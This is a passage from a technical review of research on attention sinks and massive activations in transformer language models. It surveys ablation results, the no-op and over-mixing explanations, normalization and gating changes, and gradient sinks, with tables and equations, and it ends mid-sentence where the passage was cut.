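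Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at the published coordinates in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights raised OLMo-1B's WikiText perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, and zeroing six raised Phi-3-mini's from 9.48 to 3,543. Perplexity became infinite after zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-3-8B.

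The same researchers saw no effect in five other models and argue that the phenomenon isn't universal. In those models, however, they chose the largest weights rather than the weights that produce an activation spike. Owen and colleagues found that two of the five, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, do collapse when their massive activations are zeroed directly, so choosing weights by size probably missed the ones that matter.

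A super weight also seems to do more than produce a huge constant activation. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, notes that restoring that activation after deleting the weight recovers only part of the lost performance.

The pattern extends to mixture-of-experts models, which split feed-forward blocks into many smaller networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. The critical experts are those whose outputs contain extreme activations.

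### The same edits in more models

Sun and colleagues edited only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean interventions in 2025 on the 17 models in which they had found massive activations. These are the WikiText perplexities before and after zeroing, with the opening marker included:

| Effect of zeroing | Models |
|---|---|
| Collapse | LLaMA-2-7B (5.13 to 8,977), LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07 to 6,249), LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26 to 18,441), OLMo-7B (7.14 to 15,550), Mistral-7B (4.99 to 26 million), Gemma-7B (6.40 to about $10^{24}$) |
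| Serious damage | Falcon-7B (10.89 to 109.65), Gemma-2-2B (8.05 to 101.73), Gemma-3-4B (6.88 to 172.25) |
| Little or no damage | GPT-2 (30.42 to 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40 to 64.30), OPT-6.7B (10.99 to 10.99), Falcon-2-11B (4.91 to 5.28), Gemma-2-9B (6.38 to 7.09), Gemma-3-1B (9.79 to 10.21), Gemma-3-12B (5.49 to 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) |

In the six models that collapsed, setting the massive activations to their means left WikiText perplexity unchanged to two decimal places. The evidence that they act as constants therefore extends well beyond LLaMA2. But removing them barely affected eight of the 17 models, so not every model needs them.

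Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The worst damage tends to occur in models where the values rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly, but this pattern is weak, and Gemma-7B collapses without that profile. In some of the unharmed models, the edit may not have removed the values permanently. Massive activations build up gradually over many layers in OPT and Phi-2, and grow in several steps in Falcon-2-11B, so blocks after the edited layer could have restored them. GPT-2 partly fits this explanation. Zeroing the values once barely affected it, while Li's clamping of three dimensions at every layer damaged it badly, although Li's edit also changed those dimensions on ordinary tokens.

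In the Gemma models, the effect of massive activations is hard to separate from the effect of the token that carries them. Without the opening marker, Gemma-7B has no massive activations and its WikiText perplexity is about 311 million instead of 6.40, which seems to support the bias view strongly. In Gemma-2-9B, however, leaving out the marker raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, while zeroing the massive activations with the marker in place raises it only to 7.09. Either the marker contributes something besides the massive activations, or the model can rebuild them.

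### Dependence and necessity

A collapse after an edit shows that the trained model depends on the edited value, but not that every model needs it. During training, the later layers of a model like LLaMA2-7B adjusted to a sink whose key was nearly constant. Zeroing the massive activations makes that key vary with the word, and queries trained to match the old key then distribute their attention in ways the later layers weren't trained to handle. The model would fail this way even if another design could do the same job without huge values.

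OLMo-2-7B is one such design. It has no massive activations, although its predecessor OLMo-7B collapses without them. Fine-tuning can also weaken the dependence in an existing model. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps while randomly switching off its massive weights, often at first and less as training went on. Zeroing the top three units' rows afterward lowered average accuracy from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with a drop from 76.1% to 40.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. They obtained this result with DoRA; with the more common LoRA, accuracy still fell to 47.7%. The fine-tuned model may also have learned to produce the same constants in another way, in which case it lost only its dependence on those rows.

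Owen and colleagues also trained new models to test the extra keys and values. In GPT-2, these again reduced the massive activations, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. This difference would not have been visible from validation loss alone. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100 billion tokens, the extra keys and values did not reduce the largest activation. The researchers also tried two other changes in LLaMA: Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which replaces the normalization steps with a function that squashes large inputs, and Target Variance Rescaling (TVR), which rescales the weights during training to control their spread.

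| LLaMA-1B variant | Largest activation | Median | Mean accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Extra keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Extra keys and values with TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DyT with TVR | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

With DyT and TVR together, the largest activation was 45 and accuracy matched the standard model's, so a LLaMA of this size can work without massive activations. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens in every variant. In the model with extra keys and values, it went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the opening marker. If these models have a common requirement, it seems to be a place to direct attention, and massive activations are only one way to provide it.

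## The view that sinks let attention heads do nothing

A second view is that a model may need sinks because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one. A head that matches nothing useful in the text still has to average some value vectors and add the result to the residual stream, which adds noise if the vectors come from irrelevant tokens. Attending to a sink token with a very small value vector avoids this because it adds almost nothing.

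Let $a_i$ be the weight that token $i$ gives the sink, $v_s$ the sink's value vector, and $u_i$ the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head's output is

$$o_i = a_i\,v_s + (1-a_i)\,u_i .$$

If $v_s$ is close to zero, only $(1-a_i)\,u_i$ remains, so the head adds less as $a_i$ grows. At $a_i = 0.1$ it adds 90% of what it would add without the sink, and at $a_i = 0.99$ it adds 1%. Researchers call this use of the sink a *no-op*, the programming term for an instruction that changes nothing.

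The sink can act as a constant bias instead only if $v_s$ is large enough to matter and $a_i$ is about the same for every token. The two views therefore differ on the length of $v_s$ and on whether $a_i$ depends on the token.

### Null attention and the added 1

The observation is older than the name "attention sink". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and Clark and colleagues saw a similar no-op pattern in BERT, an early transformer without a causal mask. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) cites two proposals from 2023. Xiao and colleagues conjectured that models put unneeded attention on certain tokens. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed the no-op hypothesis in *Quantizable Transformers*, and modified the attention block to remove outliers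 and make models easier to store in fewer bits.

A no-op could lead to extreme numbers because a softmax weight is never exactly zero. A head can only approach a no-op by scoring the sink far above every other token. For the sink to get 99% of the attention against 1,000 other tokens with equal scores, its score has to exceed theirs by $\ln(99 \times 1{,}000) \approx 11.5$. Every tenfold increase in the number of other tokens adds about 2.3 to this margin.

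Miller's 2023 post *Attention Is Off by One* proposed removing the constraint itself by adding 1 to the denominator. With $s_{i,j}$ for the score between query $i$ and key $j$, the weights become

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{1+\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{i,m}}} .$$

These weights can all be close to zero at once. Since $1 = e^0$, the formula is equivalent to adding an invisible token whose score and value vector are always zero. This is the same zero key and value that failed to remove massive activations from GPT-2. A head can attend to the invisible token but can't raise its score, so to do nothing, the head has to push the scores of all the real tokens far below zero.

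### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues built a task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which researchers can tell when an attention head should do nothing. Every sequence starts with an opening marker, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the generator samples the next one from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are *triggers*, and after a trigger the generator repeats the character before it. For example, if a sequence reaches "he", the next character is "h". After that "h", the letter-pair frequencies apply again.

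A feed-forward block can learn the letter pairs by itself because they depend only on the current character, but copying needs attention because the answer is one position back. The researchers trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on the task. On triggers, the head attends to the preceding character. On all other characters, it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the sequence. The paper calls the head *active* on triggers and *dormant* elsewhere. Removing the head's output left the letter-pair predictions unaffected and made copying worse than guessing. Removing the feed-forward block's output made the letter-pair predictions nearly random, while copying stayed well above chance.

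To explain why training produces this pattern, they analyzed a simplified model. Suppose the current character $v$ is not a trigger and the feed-forward block already knows the correct probabilities $p_v$. Let $\alpha$ be the score of the marker, let all other scores be zero, and let $M$ characters follow the marker, $M_k$ of them being character $k$. The model's output before the final softmax is then

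$$z = \log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k ,$$

where $\beta$ is the marker's value vector, $\xi_k$ is the size of character $k$'s value vector, and $e_k$ has a 1 in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

The first term alone gives the right answer, and the other two can only make it less accurate. The term with $\beta$ is harmless if all of its coordinates are equal, since adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last term shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. With 100 characters, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 makes this term about 220 times smaller and gives the marker 99.5% of the attention.

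Guo and colleagues prove that the two tendencies reinforce each other. When $\beta$ is a constant vector, $\alpha$ grows as half the logarithm of training time, so the sink strengthens without limit but more and more slowly. When $\alpha$ is large, the coordinates of $\beta$ converge to their common average. For a random starting vector with 64 coordinates, this convergence reduces the vector's length to about one eighth of its initial value. In the one-layer transformer, prediction errors were close to their minimum after 1,000 training steps, but the marker's score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long afterward.

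The same theorem shows that the model can also predict perfectly without a strong sink. For any $\alpha$, a suitable $\beta$ cancels the last term exactly, even when attention to the marker is weak. This cancellation relies on the analysis's assumption that the counts $M_k$ are the same in every sequence. Counts vary in real text, so no fixed $\beta$ could cancel the term every time, which may be why the trained models ended up with a large $\alpha$.

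With ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros, the model learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps and formed no sink. The softmax models formed sinks with a single layer, but they developed massive activations on the marker only with three or more layers, and only when trained with Adam rather than plain stochastic gradient descent. A head can therefore do nothing without massive activations, at least on a task this small.

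### Dormant heads and value vectors in trained models

In LLaMA2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in the middle of the network that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. They also tracked OLMo-7B across training checkpoints. As in the toy task, the opening marker's value vector shrank steadily, and the attention scores that ordinary tokens assigned to the marker converged to nearly the same value. The evidence that these scores grow logarithmically was inconclusive.

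The nearly equal scores help reconcile the no-op with the constant hidden states described earlier. The sink supplies a fixed default score, and a head attends elsewhere when another token's key scores higher, so $a_i$ varies although the sink's key doesn't. Barbero and colleagues describe a head like this in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In that head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

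Averaging over many heads in LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues also found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, from about the layer where its hidden state becomes huge. Its keys are also short, but it still attracts attention because they form a small angle with other tokens' queries, which outweighs their short length in the dot product.

Sink tokens' short value vectors are consistent with the no-op view, but they don't rule out that the sink adds a constant bias to the head's output. Suppose a sink gets 90% of a head's attention and its value vector has length 0.1, while ordinary value vectors have length 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output. The remaining 10% of attention contributes at most 0.10, and less if the other value vectors point in different directions, so the sink's constant vector could be about half of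 what the head adds.

An edit that removes only the constant is more informative. Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean doesn't do this, because it changes the sink's hidden state and so both its key and its value. The mean edit did no harm, but that result fits both views, since a reliable no-op also needs a constant key. Gu and colleagues separated key from value by training new models.

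### When sinks emerge, and why they behave like key biases

Their standard model is a small LLaMA with 10 layers, eight heads per layer and about 60 million non-embedding parameters. They trained it for 20,000 steps on five billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common afterward, reaching a sink ratio of 18.18%.

Whether sinks appear depends on how well training goes. Smaller learning rates delayed them and made them rarer. Sinks disappeared when distinct training text was cut to as little as 50 million tokens with the number of steps fixed, and a separate check indicated that overfitting was not the cause. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, raised the sink ratio from 15.20% without it to 41.08% at a strength of 0.5. Stronger decay damaged the model and eliminated the sinks. The choice of position encoding did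 not affect whether sinks appeared, and even a model with no explicit position information had a sink ratio of 20.35%.

The 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues found similar trends in Llama-style models with seven billion parameters. Its standard model had a sink ratio of 46.0%, which fell to 18.6% at a quarter of the standard learning rate and rose to 63.3% with twice as much training data. (The paper puts the standard budget at 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings, 5,000 steps of two million tokens, give 10 billion.)

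The sink's position depends on the training data. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the first token became a stronger sink, at 27.03%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved mostly to the second. When they put one fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved to that token. Barbero and colleagues found that when every training text began with the same marker, 90.84% of heads in a 120-million-parameter model had a sink on it. Leaving out the marker at test time reduced this to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first.

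Gu and colleagues gave attention heads alternatives to the sink to find out what it contributes. One was a learnable token placed before each text. The others added learned keys, values or both directly to each head.

| Addition | Sink ratio of the added key | Sink ratio of the first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 18.18% | 3.73 | yes |
| Learnable token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | yes |
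| Learnable key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | no |
| Learnable key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | no |
| Learnable vector added to the output | n/a | 17.53% | 3.73 | yes |

The row with the value fixed at zero is the strongest evidence for the no-op view. Attention to that key adds nothing to the output, yet nearly three quarters of heads used it as a sink, and the loss was the same as with a learnable value. Models of this size evidently did not need the constant vector. Gu and colleagues conclude that a sink acts as a *key bias*, a fixed key that absorbs surplus attention without contributing to the output. Their result also explains why Miller's extra token might not be enough. Both designs have a value of zero, but training can adjust the key only in Gu and colleagues' design. However, this comparison spans two architectures, because the test of the zero key used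 GPT-2.

They then fixed the added value vector at nonzero lengths. The share of heads with a sink on the added key was 70.03% at length 1, 44.43% at length 5, and 1.51% at length 20, where 25.88% of heads again had a sink on the first token. Massive activations also returned as the length grew. Training made the first token a sink again when attention to the added key was no longer harmless.

The constant could still be useful in large models. Heads in LLaMA2-7B add a nearly identical vector from the sink tokens across positions, and later layers may rely on it. A comparable test in that model would set the sink tokens' value vectors to zero and leave their keys unchanged.

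### Attention without normalization

If sinks exist because weights must sum to one, they should disappear when the weights don't have to. Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends on one score only:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)v_j, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A score of −10 gives a weight of about 0.00005. Even 1,000 tokens with that score receive a total weight of less than 0.05, so the head doesn't need a sink in order to do nothing.

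With sigmoid attention and no normalization, the sink ratio fell to 0.44%, and the loss was 3.70, against 3.73 for softmax. For this comparison, the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their sum. When they built that division into the model, so that the weights again summed to one, the sink ratio was 30.24%. Both models use the same sigmoid function, so normalization is the likely cause of the sinks. In a model with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalization lowered the sink ratio from 45.11% to 2.46% and prevented massive activations. Its loss was 3.10, against 3.07 for softmax, which is about 3% more perplexity.

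Sinks are therefore not necessary for language modeling at that scale. They could be necessary only in models that use softmax attention, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) limits its claim to those models. Learned gates that switch heads off directly also make most sinks disappear.

### The over-mixing argument

The no-op account so far concerns single heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing also protects the network as a whole. Attention replaces differences between tokens with averages. If every layer moved each hidden state halfway toward the average of all of them, the differences would be about a thousandth of their original size after ten layers. The literature calls the extreme case *rank collapse*, in which the matrix $V$ of all $n$ hidden states in a text comes within a small distance $\Delta$ of its own mean:

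$$\left\lVert V-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}V\right\rVert_F<\Delta .$$

Real transformers have residual connections and feed-forward blocks that counteract this. A weaker form, *representational collapse*, can still occur in long texts. If the last two tokens are the same, their hidden states become nearly indistinguishable.

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change in token $i$'s initial vector alters token $j$'s hidden state after $L$ layers. They prove that

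$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar A^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar A^{(l)}_{j,i}=\sum_{n=1}^{H}\left(A^{(l,n)}_{j,i}+\frac{\delta_{ij}}{H}\right).$$

The sum runs over every route by which information can pass from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each step contributes the attention weight between two tokens, summed over the $H$ heads. The term $\delta_{ij}$ accounts for the residual stream and is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ bounds how much any one layer can amplify a change.

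The first token never attends to later tokens, so it can't pass on changes from them, and the attention it receives doesn't count toward any route. In a model with one head per layer, where each token gives the sink a share $a$ of its attention, the routes into a token from all the non-sink tokens add up to $(2-a)^L$, leaving out $C^L$. For ten layers, the total is 1,024 without a sink and about 6 when $a$ is 0.8. The number of routes grows with depth, heads and text length, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

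The formula gives only an upper limit on change, so reducing that limit doesn't guarantee less actual change. The derivation leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes the weights.

To test this directly, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which keeps the number of tokens the same. They compared the hidden states before and after the change, with and without the opening marker. Without the marker, the change spread much further and attention was smoother. In a second test, they used prompts that asked for sums of increasingly many numbers. The final hidden states clustered more closely around their mean without the marker, and the difference grew with prompt length.

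These tests don't isolate the sink's effect. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B no longer predicts text without its opening marker, so the tests compare a working model with a broken one, and changes could spread through a broken model for many reasons. The first test also relies on a single altered word. A cleaner test would use a model trained without a fixed opening marker and block the sink while leaving the model's predictions mostly intact.

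Over-mixing also has difficulty explaining the one-layer model of Guo and colleagues, which forms a strong sink even though it has no later layers in which mixing could accumulate. Avoiding noise in a single head's output is therefore enough to produce sinks, and preventing over-mixing may be an additional reason for them in deep models.

### Model size and training length

The Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction about size. Barbero and colleagues used a strict threshold of 0.8 and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

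| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The threshold matters because at 0.3, nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B already has a sink, which leaves little room for larger models to score higher. Gu and colleagues used 0.3 and saw a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family, while LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B differed by less than one percentage point. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they differ in width as well as depth.

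Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts formed essentially no sinks. Sinks became much more common as length increased, before leveling off, and all the models reached similar losses. Gu and colleagues similarly found that sinks did not form when each token could attend only to a small window of preceding tokens. Both results fit the over-mixing argument, but they fit the simpler no-op account equally well, because a head that can attend to more irrelevant tokens has more noise to suppress.

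In their 7B runs, Sun and colleagues varied the range of positions at which the model's predictions counted toward the training loss, and the results seem to show the opposite.

| Positions that counted | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
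| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Sun and colleagues infer that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. In their account, sinks help heads that specialize in nearby words ignore distant ones, which is of little use in a model trained only on late positions. If they are right, a model trained only for long contexts should have weak sinks, while Barbero and colleagues would expect strong ones.

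The last four rows are inconclusive because the researchers computed every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. A model trained only on positions from 1,024 onward was never penalized for bad predictions at the first 64 positions. Later tokens still attended to those positions, so training shaped their keys and values, but it put little pressure on their queries to produce a no-op. A sink ratio of 13.0% or 1.2% therefore describes the model's behavior at positions where it was never trained to predict, and doesn't show how much attention tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096 gave to the first token.

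The largest activations suggest that the first token may have kept a special role. They rose to about ten times the standard model's value in the run on positions 1,024 to 4,096, but much less in the run on 2,048 to 4,096. Huge activations don't prove there is a sink, and a measurement of attention from late tokens to early ones in these models is still missing.

The first three rows are a fairer test of Barbero and colleagues' prediction because in all of them the 64 measured positions lie within the trained range. Lengthening that range from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio by only four percentage points, and none of the increase came after 1,024. This fits the leveling off in the small models, where the steep rise began from a length of 128. The rows don't support the idea that sinks keep strengthening as training texts grow into the thousands of tokens, at least by a measure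 that counts heads above 0.3 on short inputs.

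## The view that sinks and massive activations are removable by-products of architecture

OLMo-2-7B works without massive activations, and models with sigmoid attention work without sinks. These cases suggest that both phenomena are by-products of design choices and that other choices can avoid them. Sun and colleagues (2026) claim that training can suppress either phenomenon separately with no loss in prediction quality. On this view, the two occur together only because of the particular way standard transformers combine normalization and attention. The claim is about what training can produce, so it can hold even if an already trained model collapses when researchers zero its massive activations.

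They trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch on DCLM, a public collection of web text, changing one setting at a time. They then measured perplexity, sink ratio and the largest activation on web pages from C4. Their sink ratio counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text passes the 0.3 threshold, so a sink that moved from the first token to the third would still count.

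| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Query-key variant of the extra normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

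### Changing the normalization

A standard transformer normalizes what a block receives but not what it adds to the residual stream. *Sandwich normalization* adds a second RMSNorm at the block's output:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\left(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\right).$$

With a width of 4,096, no coordinate of the block's output can then exceed 64 times its learned gain, so a block would need a gain of about 40 to write a value like the 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B in one step. The largest activation fell to about a seventh of its standard value, while the sink ratio hardly changed.

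Sun and colleagues took the query-key variant from Olmo 3, a later model in the same family as OLMo-2-7B. In this variant, the attention block normalizes only its queries and keys instead of its whole input. The largest activation was 92, too small to count as massive. The researchers infer that massive activations in standard models serve mainly to influence queries and keys.

DynamicTanh (DyT) squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate doesn't shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm, and growing one would not produce a constant key. The model trained with DyT didn't develop a huge coordinate, but it had more sink heads than the standard model, and the first token was still the sink. Sun and colleagues don't identify how the sink forms without one. Their result agrees with the one-billion-parameter DyT model that Owen and colleagues trained, and together these runs show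 that sinks can form without massive activations.

Changing the feed-forward block did not remove either phenomenon. When the older GeLU design replaced SwiGLU, perplexity stayed at 10.1, the sink ratio rose to 69.3% and the largest activation was 3,369. When attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the largest activation still reached 637, with a sink ratio of 73.9% and a perplexity of 10.8. The quadratic amplifier therefore produces large values efficiently but is not necessary for them. Without it, they accumulate over several layers.

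The size of the attention heads had a larger effect on sinks. When Sun and colleagues cut the length of each head's queries and keys from 128 to 8, the sink ratio fell to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291. They argue that a short key leaves too little room to separate the sink from ordinary tokens. But perplexity also rose to 11.3, and poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks anyway. Using 512 of these small heads instead of 32 restored the total width and gave a sink ratio of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7.

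### Gated attention

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, an off switch should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with a learned gate on each head's output:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta\,x_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's usual output for token $i$, $x_i$ is that token's normalized hidden state, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. When $W_\theta x_i$ is −5 in every coordinate, the gate lets through less than 1% of the output, regardless of which tokens the head attends to.

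The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared five positions for the gate. They trained each version of a mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens. The model had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for each token. The standard version had a perplexity of 6.026. Gating the head's output lowered it to 5.761, and gating the value vectors lowered it to 5.820. Gates on the queries, on the keys or after the output matrix that combines the heads left it between 5.981 and 6.017.

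The difference between the two useful positions shows why the gate has to depend on the current token:

$$\text{output gate: } \sigma(W_\theta x_i)\odot\sum_{j\le i}A_{i,j}\,v_j, \qquad \text{value gate: } \sum_{j\le i}A_{i,j}\left(\sigma(W_\theta x_j)\odot v_j\right).$$

A value gate depends on the earlier token $j$, so it has the same effect for every later token that attends to $j$. If a head should copy token $j$ when processing one later token but do nothing at the next, a value gate can't make that distinction, and the head still needs a sink. An output gate depends on the hidden state of the token being processed, so it can pass the head's output at the first of these tokens and suppress it at the second.

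Qiu and colleagues measured the first token's average share of attention and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output, one per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
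| Value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The value gate reduced the largest activation by 88% but left a substantial sink. In Qiu and colleagues' own figures, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 29.7%, although they write that the gate did not reduce it. Their broader conclusion that a sink doesn't require massive activations still holds.

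The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 can never close, and it left the sink almost intact. This fits the no-op account, in which gates remove sinks by letting a head output almost nothing. It still achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices are two linear maps in succession, which limits what the head can compute. Normalizing each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847. The better predictions of gated models are therefore not evidence that sinks were harmful.

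The 7B experiments by Sun and colleagues reproduce the main pattern in a different architecture. Gates computed from the current hidden state reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% with one gate per channel and 6.4% with one per head, but a single gate shared by all heads left it at 31.2%. The ratio stayed above 41% with gates that were the same for every input and with gates computed from the token's position. Gates computed from the token's initial embedding left it at 31.1%, so the token's identity alone is not enough to determine when a head should switch off.

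### How far the independence claim holds

Sun and colleagues claim that sinks and massive activations can each be removed without the other. There is good evidence that massive activations can be removed while sinks remain, since sandwich normalization and DynamicTanh do largely that without raising perplexity. The evidence that sinks can be removed while massive activations remain is much weaker. Effective gates removed both. Among the runs that kept perplexity near the standard model's, only those trained on late positions had a collapsed sink ratio and surviving massive activations, and the ratio was measured on 64-token texts, which are a poor test of sinks in those models.

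Their tables also give only one figure per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so small differences, such as 46.0% against 44.7%, may be noise. Perplexity can fail to reflect damage to a model, as Owen and colleagues showed when they tested GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

The evidence that gates do not harm performance is broader. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the per-channel output gate raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.79% to 60.82%, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 52.92% to 55.27%. In a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130, even though Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters the same.

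Gating also made training more stable. With a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train on one trillion tokens, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. In a shorter run at the same learning rate, sandwich normalization lowered perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407. Gating and sandwich normalization both limit massive activations, and Qiu and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

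### Gradient sinks

None of this explains why standard training produces huge values. Each block receives a normalized input, so the raw size of a hidden state has little direct effect on what the next block computes. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the size matters during training, when *gradients* travel backward through the network. A gradient describes how small changes to a vector would change the loss.

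For the value vector of a sink token $s$, the gradient in one head is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=s}^{T}A_{t,s}\,g_t ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at the head's output for token $t$. Take a text of 2,048 tokens in which every token gives half its attention to the first. The weights in the sum then add up to about 1,024 for the sink, while an ordinary token's weights average about 0.5. Any component that the gradients $g_t$ have in common reaches the sink about 2,000 times more strongly. Chen and Yao call this a *gradient sink*. In Llama-style models with roughly 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, they observed sharp spikes in the first token's value and key gradients, with the larger spikes in the value gradients.

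RMSNorm weakens gradients on the way back. If $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert\le\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal{L}\rVert ,$$

where $g_i$ are the learned gains and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of the hidden state. In the earlier worked example, the token with massive activations had a root-mean-square size of 46.4, against 0.5 for an ordinary token, so this upper limit is about 93 times lower for it. Chen and Yao therefore interpret massive activations as a response to the sink: the sink concentrates gradients on one token, and huge values keep them in check. This can be true even if massive activations cause the sink when a finished model processes a text, because the two accounts concern different stages.

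To test the idea, they trained models with *V-scale*, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v ,$$

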